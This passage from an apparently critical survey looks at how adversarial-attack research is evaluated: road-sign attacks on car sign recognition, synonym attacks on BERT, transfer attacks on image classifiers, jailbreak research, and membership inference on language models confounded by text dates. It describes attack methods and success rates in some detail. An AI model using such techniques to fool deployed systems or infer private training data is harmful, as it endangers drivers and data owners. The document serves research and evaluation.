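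So the attacker who hides a sign carries a universal burden of the kind that usually falls on the defender. The reversal is only partial, however, as we can see by writing out the claims. The attacker claims:

there is an altered sign such that, at every moment, the car misses it.

The defender claims:

for every altered sign, there is some moment at which the car detects it.

An attacker who wants to hide a road sign from a recognition system has to fool the system at every moment, but can choose the sign and discard any number of designs that fail. The defender needs to recognize the sign at only one moment, but has to do so for every sign an attacker might choose. Against faked signs, the defender has to stop every possible sign at every moment.

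The independence assumption exaggerates these effects. Consecutive frames look similar, so a sign that fools the car at one moment will probably fool it at the next. If each attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, the hiding attack in our example would work 90% of the time and the faking attack 10%. The success rates against a real car should fall between these figures and the ones from the formulas.

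For safety, the team drove at only 5 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, so if it needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances. At 25 miles per hour, it would get four or five, and the same 90% attack would succeed about 60% of the time. The tests on the garage roof may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a street.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its STOP sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The team says only that memory may be a major factor.

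The team rescored the three earlier hiding attacks with a version of the formula that lets success vary with distance and averages over likely speeds and memory times. Even against detectors whose internals the attacker knew, RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. The SIB paper had also proposed a faking attack, which looked weaker than its hiding attack when measured frame by frame. With memory taken into account, the faking attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, about twice as often as the hiding attack.

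A main contribution of the SIB paper was a nested pattern for fake signs, with an inner part that works at short range and an outer part that works at long range. Applying it to RP2 raised success from under 70% to over 80% of frames. Under the new measure, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%, so the extra design work would achieve almost nothing against a car with this kind of memory.

### Text, where the authors set the limits

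Physical conditions limit attacks on road signs, because a sign that fools a model only as an image file will fail in a road test. In text, researchers have to decide for themselves which changes are fair, and a loose standard produces a high success rate.

Researchers saw early on that image attacks would not work unchanged on text. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the usual small perturbations often look unnatural and don't apply to language. They searched instead among the outputs of a generative network, so that each candidate would be a readable sentence. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, introduced their work as papers of this kind typically do, by saying that others had shown adversarial examples in image classification and speech recognition and that they would now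 show them in language. Their attack, known as GeneticAttack, replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer.

They also tried adversarial training as a defense, and it gave no robustness. The same failure would have left nothing to publish in a defense paper, but they presented it as further evidence of how strong and diverse their adversarial examples were.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) found in *Elephant in the Room* that most attacks on text derive from methods for images. A slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an attacker changes "amazing" to "awful" in a positive review, a model that then labels the review negative is correct. An adversarial text therefore has to keep its correct label and read naturally, and Xu and colleagues say that most earlier studies had largely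 ignored both conditions. Of the six attacks they tested, those closest to the sign attack on images tended to produce incoherent text.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined GeneticAttack and the later TextFooler, two attacks that were said to preserve meaning and grammar. Human judges rated how far they agreed that an altered text kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling", so it was reasonable for the model to classify the altered review as negative.

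Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits. They required replacement words to be much closer in meaning and the whole sentence to stay closer to the original, and they rejected any change that a grammar checker flagged. They used human ratings to set the thresholds for meaning. In each case they attacked BERT, a widely used language model, trained either to judge reviews or to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

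| Data | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the drop in attack success came from the requirement to preserve meaning. Removing the grammar check while keeping the other limits raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Removing the limit on word similarity instead raised it to between 53% and 87%.

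The stricter figures probably understate how often a fair attack could succeed. An automatic threshold high enough to exclude most bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones. The attack also only swaps synonyms, and a method that rephrased whole sentences might find more failures. Morris and colleagues conclude only that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks. They add that some attackers have less need for strict limits, such as spammers, who may not care much about grammar.

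Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler allowed worse substitutions. When they ran both search methods under the same limits on the MR data, GeneticAttack's was slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's search was much faster, though. Under the strict limits, it needed about 27 queries to the model for each text, while GeneticAttack's needed more than 4,400.

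Attacks on text are harder to check than attacks on images, which weakens one of the advantages that attack papers usually have. Anyone can check an image attack by measuring the change and running the model, but with text a person also has to judge whether the model's answer should have changed. If some of the attack's "successes" are texts whose correct label has changed, the model's true robust accuracy may be higher than its accuracy under attack, so the attack no longer gives a reliable upper bound. Loose limits on how the text may be changed can therefore inflate an attack paper's results, much as weak attacks can inflate a defense paper's.

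### What the new domains revealed

The failures these attacks find are a real weakness in the models, though they are far less common than the original papers' inflated success rates suggested. One example that survived the stricter limits is a review that begins "Skip the film and buy". Changing "film" to "films" made BERT call it positive. On the MR training data, the strict attack still found 825 adversarial examples in 9,595 reviews.

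The driving attacks can be justified in a similar way. Before the tests on the garage roof, nobody could have known that a leading brand's STOP sign detection would be more vulnerable to RP2 than the academic models were. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer, which now has a specific fault to fix. Working with real cars also led them to the memory feature, which nobody had analyzed for security. Designers can now consider a trade-off, because keeping signs in memory for longer makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car but easier to deceive the car with a fake one.

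But most of this understanding came from researchers who retested published attacks under harder conditions. The first paper to attack a new domain could be published without such tests. RP2 came out in 2018, but Shen and colleagues didn't test STOP sign attacks on a whole simulated car until 2022. Their results often contradicted those from testing the detector alone. Kevin Eykholt, who led the work on RP2, was later one of the researchers who complained that reviewers go too easy on attack papers.

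These papers tend not to address whether anyone would carry out the attacks. Carlini and colleagues remarked in a footnote that the road sign scenario appears often in the literature but may matter little in practice, since attackers have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. The scenario is more useful as a test of the technology than as a description of a likely crime.

The incentives also favor correcting an attack paper with another attack. The 2023 simulation study found that earlier attacks had no effect on the car's driving, which would have been a reassuring result on its own. The study then presented a stronger attack that did have an effect, which made the paper more useful and also added to the number of published attacks.

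## Transfer attacks on image classifiers: what counts as new

Researchers can publish another attack without finding a new domain. Many papers improve a known attack on the same image classifiers that everyone else uses. The busiest area of this work is transfer attacks, which carry adversarial examples from a surrogate model to a target model. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, the review that cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Major security and machine learning conferences had published 102 of the 164 attacks.

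Many transfer attacks differ from earlier ones in one component and have reported success rates a few points higher. When other researchers compared them under equal conditions, some improvements disappeared, but others were large.

### Why there are so many variants

Most transfer attacks start from the many-step attack described earlier. The attacker downloads a surrogate and repeats the following step, keeping every pixel within the perturbation bound:

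new x′ = x′ + α × sign(gradient of loss(f(T(x′)), y)).

Here f is the surrogate, α is the step size, and T is any change the attacker makes to the image before giving it to the surrogate. In the basic attack, T leaves the image unchanged. After the last step, the attacker sends x′ to the target, hoping that the target misclassifies it too.

An image altered to fool one network, the surrogate, often fails to fool others because it fits the surrogate too closely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The basic many-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on only 7.5%. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on just 49.2% of images but did better on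 the transformer, at 11.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, sort the remedies into five families. Four of them each change one part of the formula:

- The update rule. A 2018 attack called MI adds momentum, which means that it follows a running total of past gradients. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3, then −1, then +3. The basic attack moves the pixel up, down and up again. The running totals are 3, 2 and 5, so MI moves it up every time.
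- The input. DI, from 2019, resizes the image by a random amount and pads the edges before computing each gradient, so the result depends less on exactly how the surrogate handles one version of the image.
- The loss. Some attacks try to disturb the signals in the network's middle layers, which different networks are more likely to share, and pay less attention to its final answer.
- The surrogate. An attacker can train it differently, or change how the gradient passes through it.

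The fifth family trains a second network that produces the whole change to the image in one pass.

Because the first four parts are separate, researchers can mix them. Zhao and colleagues tested three update rules and five methods in each of the other three families. If an attack could use one of these options or none for each part, there would be 4 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 864 possible attacks. Not all of the combinations would work well, but there is clearly room for many papers.

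Testing a variant also takes little computing. Running fifty variants on 1,000 images for ten steps each takes about half a million forward-and-backward passes, less than a hundredth of the number in the modest adversarial training run counted earlier.

### A 2019 attack that its successors did not beat

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacks that alter the input can each average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image, and all of them are more successful with more copies. The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix used several copies for the new attack but compared it with older attacks that used only one.

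With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the older attack, DI, succeeded 76.46% of the time and VT 68.62% when both used 20 copies. With one copy, DI succeeded 65.38% of the time. VT's apparent gain of about three points over that result came from its extra copies, which would have helped DI more.

The next table gives results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five copies for every attack. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, like the surrogate.

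| Attack | Published | What it does to each copy | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | | Nothing | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | CVPR 2019 | Resizes and pads it | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| TI | CVPR 2019 | Shifts it | 96.9% | 34.5% |
| SI | ICLR 2020 | Scales its pixel values | 93.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | CVPR 2021 | Adds random noise | 95.4% | 35.9% |
| Admix | ICCV 2021 | Blends in an image of something else | 86.7% | 26.5% |

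Zhao and colleagues write that DI and TI did best in every setting. Their figures support this for DI on all four undefended targets, but VT beat TI on two of them, including the transformer. VT also did slightly better than DI against some defenses.

They attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies, which they measured by how much each alteration changes the surrogate's score for its top answer. The change was 0.23 for DI and at most 0.0017 for TI, SI and VT, while Admix shifted the score in the opposite direction. This explanation fits the best and worst attacks, but it fits those in between less well, because VT's copies varied less than SI's and VT still transferred better to all four undefended targets.

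In the other families, newer attacks did better, but the newest was rarely the best. These are average success rates on the four undefended targets, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' results:

| What the attack changes | Best attack | Newest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | PI (2021), 69.8% | PI (2021), 69.8% |
| Input | DI (2019), 76.2% | Admix (2021), 62.5% |
| Loss | FIA (2021), 86.2% | NAA (2022), 83.0% |
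| Surrogate | RFA (2021), 87.0% | DSM (2023), 67.8% |
| Uses a trained generator | CDA (2019), 94.6% | BIA (2022), 83.4% |

Some of these comparisons put the newer attack at a disadvantage. BIA, for instance, is designed for cases where the surrogate and target were trained on different data, and this test included no such cases. Zhao and colleagues also tested each attack's central idea alone, although the original papers often combined it with others. When they added a method from another family, the ranking within each family stayed mostly the same.

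Even a real gain in success may come with larger changes to the image, which the usual tables leave out. All these attacks kept to the same L∞ bound, but attacks within that bound can still differ in how much they alter the image overall. By a standard measure of image quality, the average squared change was roughly twice as large under MI as under the basic attack, and about two and a half times as large under CDA. Ten graduate students who compared pairs of altered images judged those from the generator attacks the worst in quality.

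### Equal steps are not equal conditions

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues object that real attackers care about time and success, and that a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. They tested attacks that try to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. Tests of such attacks commonly stop after 40 steps.

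Even after 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM, which combines the 2018 form of momentum with DI, was slightly less successful than SMI-FGSM, a 2022 attack with a more elaborate form of momentum. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, so it could take about twice as many steps in the same time, and it then had a higher success rate. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than an attack based on Admix took to run 40 steps. The newer idea still had value, since a stronger version of the 2022 attack reached about 85%.

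Stopping the attack as soon as it fools the surrogate also gives a misleading result. In these tests, the surrogate misclassified every image almost immediately, but the attack's success rate on the target kept rising for much longer.

Wang and colleagues set out to benchmark attacks fairly, and their results show how hard that is. They single out VMI-FGSM, which is VT with momentum and averaged 52.7% over 13 models, including the surrogate. They list 21 attacks after it that modify the update rule, apparently in order of publication, and 10 of these have lower averages. Of the two they name, AI-FGTM, at 36.3%, did worse than the 2018 momentum attack, at 38.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM, at 39.9%, did barely better. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

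They are probably right about some of them, but their comparison gives every attack the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation. At each step, VMI-FGSM averages gradients from several nearby images, whereas AI-FGTM computes only one gradient. Some of the attacks that scored below VMI-FGSM might beat it if given equal computing time. The number of image copies each attack averages over probably also explains why Admix beats DI in this benchmark, by 56.6% to 49.6%, even though DI clearly beat Admix in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues treat the version of DI that averages over several resized copies as a separate attack, DEM, which scored 68.1%, well ahead of Admix.

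Results also depend on the choice of target models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retests 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. Earlier tests had mostly transferred attacks between convolutional networks, which resemble one another. On the wider set, the ranking of the attacks changed, and no single adversarial example fooled every model. Suya and colleagues similarly found that when almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, the test can't separate good attacks from bad ones. Against a network protected by adversarial training, the best and worst attacks were up to 30 points apart.

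Attackers can also differ in what they know. In Suya and colleagues' tests, ODS-RGF, a query-based attack, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square Attack. But ODS-RGF also had four surrogates, which the Square Attack lacked. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried images made to fool the surrogates, and ran the Square Attack only on those that didn't transfer. It then needed 117 queries, less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF, and succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

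Transfer attacks have still improved. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF, a recent attack that changes the update rule, had an average success rate of 77.5%, and OPS, which alters the input, averaged 91.2%. OPS fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for the 2018 momentum attack. We would need running times to know how much of this gain comes from extra computing, but the setup of the comparison is unlikely to explain all of such a large gain. Zhao and colleagues also tried their attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose design and training data they didn't know. The basic attack changed the service's top label for 55 of 100 images, and the best generator attack changed it for 94. Any change counted as a success, so some of the new labels may have been near-synonyms of the old ones.

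### How a few points become a paper

A reviewer of a transfer attack paper can quickly check whether the technique is new and whether its success rate is the highest in the table. VT with 20 copies would pass both checks against DI with one. The reviewer has to compare the two attacks' settings to notice the unequal number of copies, and someone has to rerun DI with 20 copies to find out how much the difference matters. All five input attacks in the earlier table appeared at leading conferences, though that alone doesn't show what persuaded the reviewers.

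A new attack's higher success rate may be partly luck. Zhao and colleagues found no statistical analysis in any of the original papers on the 23 attacks they examined. If an attack succeeds on 65% of 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, as large as many reported improvements. Testing both attacks on the same images reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but authors would still have to calculate that uncertainty.

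A small gain in robustness is harder to present as an advance than a small gain in attack success. Suppose one team raises an attack's success rate from 65% to 68%, and another raises a classifier's robust accuracy by the same amount. Later work can't undo the attack's extra successes, but a better attack could erase the gain in robustness, so the defenders must rule out far more before they can claim it. If the gain came from patient tuning of adversarial training, the technique won't look new either.

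But an attack paper usually also claims that its attack works better than earlier ones. This claim can be as fragile as a defense's robust accuracy, for much the same reason. Attack researchers choose and tune the older attacks they hope to beat, just as defenders choose the attacks in their own tests. They have little to gain from strengthening those older attacks, for example by giving DI another 19 copies.

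A mistake does less damage to an attack paper than to a defense paper. When Zhao and colleagues retested Admix, it no longer improved on DI, but it still fooled DenseNet-121 more often than the basic attack did. By contrast, a defense whose accuracy under attack falls to 0% gives its users no protection.

Correcting such comparisons can take years. Suya and colleagues cite a 2022 preprint by Zhao and colleagues on how to evaluate transfer attacks. The full study appeared in a journal in 2026, about five years after Admix. One case can't show whether journals and conferences prefer new attacks to retests.

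Suya and colleagues also found several realistic settings that attack researchers had rarely studied. Commercial services often return scores for only a few of the most likely labels, yet just one of the 164 attacks was designed for that. Nobody had studied an attacker who has many images from a source unlike the target's training data, which is what most outsiders could collect from the internet. Suya and colleagues suspect that these problems are technically harder. There are also fewer earlier attacks to beat, and a paper that reports 30% success without a familiar benchmark may look weaker than one that raises success from 65% to 68% on a familiar one.

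### New vulnerabilities and better exploits

Researchers who attack language models have the same argument about novelty. In a post on ICLR's blog site, *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for higher accuracy on the same photographs. He asks researchers to decide whether they are looking for a new vulnerability, which would help explain how a model's security fails, or a slightly better way to exploit a known one. He calls the latter "not very interesting academically". He thinks a conference paper should break a system that its makers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of model or threat, rather than gain an extra 5% on models that everyone knows are vulnerable.

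Rando adds that researchers still test robustness with GCG, an early automated attack on language models, rather than its marginally better successors. If nobody adopts the successors even as tools, their higher success rates have been of little use. Similarly, Wang and colleagues build the image attacks in four of their six categories on the 2018 momentum attack by default, although their own table lists many update rules that transfer better.

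Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work is valuable too, because it draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people could often learn more by working on a more promising problem. He also concedes that authors are bad judges of their own work's importance, since most believe theirs is the paper worth writing.

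Transfer attacks offer some evidence for the reply. Zhao and colleagues tested them on DiffPure, a 2022 defense that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. DiffPure had reported better robustness to white-box attacks than adversarial training. The basic transfer attack succeeded against it only 13.1% of the time, but CDA succeeded 62.0% of the time. CDA makes smooth, large-scale patterns, which DiffPure's fine-grained noise doesn't obscure. NRP, a network trained to clean such patterns from images, had the opposite weakness. CDA succeeded against it only 3.9% of the time, but PI succeeded 93.3% of the time. Each defense worked against changes like those its designers had used to build it.

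The adversarially trained network was much more robust. It already misclassified 22.2% of ordinary images, and CDA raised that only to 26.0%. Only one attack raised the error rate substantially, by using a surrogate that had also been adversarially trained.

A researcher with only the basic attack would have missed DiffPure's weakness, so having many kinds of attack was useful. The result was also worthwhile by Rando's standard, because it exposed a failure in a defense people believed was strong. It counts as a break only if DiffPure claimed robustness to changes that large, as Zhao and colleagues say it did. But the result did not depend on the latest gains of a few points in attack success rate. CDA dates from 2019, three years before DiffPure, so anyone testing the defense when it came out could have used it.

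## Membership inference on language models: attacks that were wrong

A transfer attack that turns out to be no better than an older one still fools a model, but some membership inference attacks on language models lost almost all their apparent success after other researchers corrected the tests. Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Companies often keep that data secret, so writers could use a reliable attack to show that a company had trained on their books, and researchers could use one to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a benchmark.

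From 2023 on, researchers proposed about a dozen attacks and reported that they worked well. In most tests, the texts in the training data were older than the texts outside it, so a method could succeed by sorting texts by age, without revealing anything about the model.

### How researchers score an attack

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, based on the tokens before it. The text's loss is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign that a text was in the training data.

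But repetitive text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Most other attacks are meant to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model, on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's size after compression, since repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the model's training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Researchers also report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags a fixed share of non-members, such as 1%, where guessing would find 1% of the members.

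### When dates give the answer

The best non-members are texts set aside at random before training, but most developers of large models don't release any. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) recounts how two teams looked for substitutes in 2023. Both teams took members from sources that developers commonly use, and non-members that appeared in the same sources after the model's training cutoff. Weijia Shi and colleagues built a dataset called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. They reported an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA and 0.88 on a similar set of book excerpts. Meeus led the other team, which reported 0.86 on books and 0.68 on academic papers.

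Dates alone can produce scores like these. Suppose the latest years mentioned in four members are 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2016, and the latest years mentioned in four non-members are 2010, 2023, 2023 and 2024. (The 2010 article is new but mentions only old dates.) We ignore the language model and rank the articles by year, treating the earliest as the most likely member. The 2008 article ranks above all four non-members, and each of the other members ranks above three. The member therefore ranks higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, which gives an AUC of 13/16, or 0.81.

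We would get the same 0.81 for a model trained on none of the eight articles. If someone had picked the four training articles at random from the eight, ranking by year would score 0.5 on average.

Dates can also help an attack that does use the model. A model trained in 2022 has no information about the people and events of 2023, so its loss tends to be higher on newer articles, regardless of which older articles it trained on.

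### The same attacks with proper non-members

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by attacking the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a separate test set from the same sources. Duan and colleagues took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, and tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Every AUC was below 0.6 on every source except GitHub, a site for computer code. On the Pile as a whole, the loss attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.513, and the best attack, which used a reference model, had an AUC of 0.558.

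They then kept the Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. Every attack on the largest model did better:

| Attack | AUC, non-members from the test set | AUC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with slightly altered texts | 0.520 | 0.626 |

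This shows that a gap in dates alone can produce high scores. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier teams' setups, so they did not determine whether dates explained all of the earlier results.

Even in proper test sets, non-members overlap with the training data, because texts on the internet repeat each other. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with little overlap, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. But this filter also selects unusual non-members, and Duan and colleagues advised against using it in benchmarks. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts alone could separate members from non-members in the strictly filtered sets, with an AUC of 0.78 on medical papers. On GitHub, the one source where the attacks seemed to work, word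 counts reached 0.68 even with a milder filter, so the attacks' results there may have the same flaw.

### Attacks that never consult the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify members without using the language model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack found 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Das and colleagues found 52.3% by checking whether the latest date in each text was before 2023. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, where it found 94.7% of members.

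Their blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined. These are five of them:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
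| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some clues were much less obvious than dates. The Gutenberg members and non-members were deliberately chosen from the same period, 1850 to 1910, but the non-members were added to the website later, after it changed the text it puts at the start of each book. Links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html", and such differences revealed which books were members. In LAION-MI, translation software had produced the non-members' captions, so a stray Russian letter suggested a member.

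On the other three datasets, the blind methods outperformed the attacks by less than a percentage point. Duan and colleagues had built two of those three to show the effect of a gap in dates, so the flaws in those two were expected. The blind classifiers also had an advantage because they trained on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't need. But if word counts can separate the two groups, a high published AUC still can't show that an attack found any trace of training, though it doesn't prove that the attack found none.

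Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently and released their first version in the same week. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, and 0.69 on the academic papers that Meeus had used in 2023. They then ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model, using members and non-members from the Pile that word counts could not separate, and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. Five attacks from 2024, reported as improvements on earlier ones, did no better than the rest.

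Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, found a way to get matched groups from any model whose developers publish its saved versions and the order of its training data. They take a version saved partway through training and use the texts it had already been trained on as members and the texts that come later as non-members. Since the developers shuffled the data, the two groups should be alike. None of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the six, MoPe, which the same four researchers had presented in 2023, scored between 0.487 and 0.504.

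According to Meeus and colleagues, other researchers had also used the flawed datasets to study defenses, testing whether watermarks protect privacy and whether a model has really "unlearned" a text. Researchers can't determine either with an attack that mostly detects dates.

### A claim that needs a control group

Anyone can check an adversarial image by running the model on it, but membership attacks offer no such check. Running the model again only returns the same score, and the answer lies in training data that the attacker usually can't see. So researchers have to argue from averages over many texts, and their claim has two parts:

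members score higher than non-members, and

no difference between the two groups, apart from the training, accounts for this.

The first part is easy to establish. The second covers every way in which the groups might differ, so a single counterexample can defeat it. The counterexample was dates for WikiMIA and the website's formatting for the Gutenberg books. Das and colleagues refuted these attack papers by finding counterexamples, which is how attackers usually refute defenses.

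As with defenses, passing a test is weak evidence, because one classifier may be able to separate two groups that another can't. In their *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues compared papers from the last month of a model's training data with papers from the month after. Their word-count classifier scored only 0.53, close to guessing. But Das and colleagues searched a similar dataset for rare words that were more common in the earlier month, such as "speaker-dependent", and did slightly better than the best published attack.

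Random assignment is the closest equivalent to a certified defense's proof. If researchers choose the training texts by coin flip, the included and excluded texts will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to check.

Extraction attacks come much closer to proving that a model was trained on a particular passage. If a model receives the first half of a long, unusual passage and completes it word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The membership attacks discussed here are meant to detect much weaker signs of training, so they need a control group.

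### Did reviewers ask for one?

The two studies that introduced the flawed method appeared at ICLR and USENIX Security in 2024. Another paper on a membership inference attack won a best paper award at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Pratyush Maini and Anshuman Suri soon questioned, in the title of a reassessment, whether that paper's method would "hold up". Das and colleagues credit what appears to be the same method with one of the best published results on BookMIA, a dataset whose members and non-members can be told apart by word counts.

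A word-count classifier takes much less work than running a large language model, so reviewers could reasonably have asked for one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that by 2020 nearly all new image defenses came with an adaptive attack, but there was no comparable custom for membership attacks. The first two teams have more excuse than later authors, because they wrote before Duan and colleagues published their warning in February 2024. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten further attacks tested on such datasets, the latest from September 2024, although five of the 2024 papers also used data that Duan and colleagues had released.

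This is evidence that reviewers missed a serious error in attack papers, but not that they were more lenient with attacks than with defenses, since they also accepted defenses with impossible accuracy figures. In both cases, authors designed their own test, and reviewers didn't find out whether something trivial could explain the result. ICLR's reviews are public, so someone could check how often reviewers of these attacks asked where the non-members came from.

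The corrections may have been harder to publish. The bibliography of *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists the critique by Das and colleagues at an IEEE S&P workshop, not at the main conference, but Das and colleagues may have preferred a workshop. The problem also continued after the critiques. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it examines.

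### Where membership inference works

Near-chance results don't prove that training leaves no trace, since a better attack might find one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known attacks, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many models, each on a random half of the same collection of texts, so about half of the models had trained on any given text. LiRA compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that didn't.

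With 128 reference models, the attack clearly beat guessing. Its AUC was 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters but only 0.553 on one with a billion. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that Hayes and colleagues trained in the standard way, with a single pass through the amount of text recommended for its size. When they trained a small model with two passes through half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Training 128 reference models takes over a hundred times as much computing as training the target, so this attack lacks the usual advantage of needing less computing than a defense.

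Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a more realistic training run. They used OLMo 2 1B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They paired thousands of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They then repeated a late stage of the official training with these insertions. The reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data except for the substitutions.

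Training once on a document raised the probability the model gave each of the document's tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the probability rose more for the inserted document than for its partner. Attacks without a reference model still had an AUC no higher than 0.566. With the institute's model as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack found only 3.8% of members when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

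The attack is a poor basis for accusing anyone. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be right.

Attacks are more likely to succeed if the model saw a document several times. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers into the training data eight times and detected 79% of them at the same false positive rate, though they had only about a hundred pairs for this test. Meeus and colleagues saw a similar pattern with artificial sentences that researchers had planted in CroissantLLM's training data. The best attack's AUC was 0.70 for sentences repeated 1,000 times.

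Testing many documents together helps even more. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attacks work on language models only in this way, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes testing whether a model trained on a whole dataset. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, combining the scores of 20 documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990. They could detect the training about four times in five with 13 matched pairs. They would have needed 87 pairs if the reference had been an earlier public version of the model, which an outsider could actually get.

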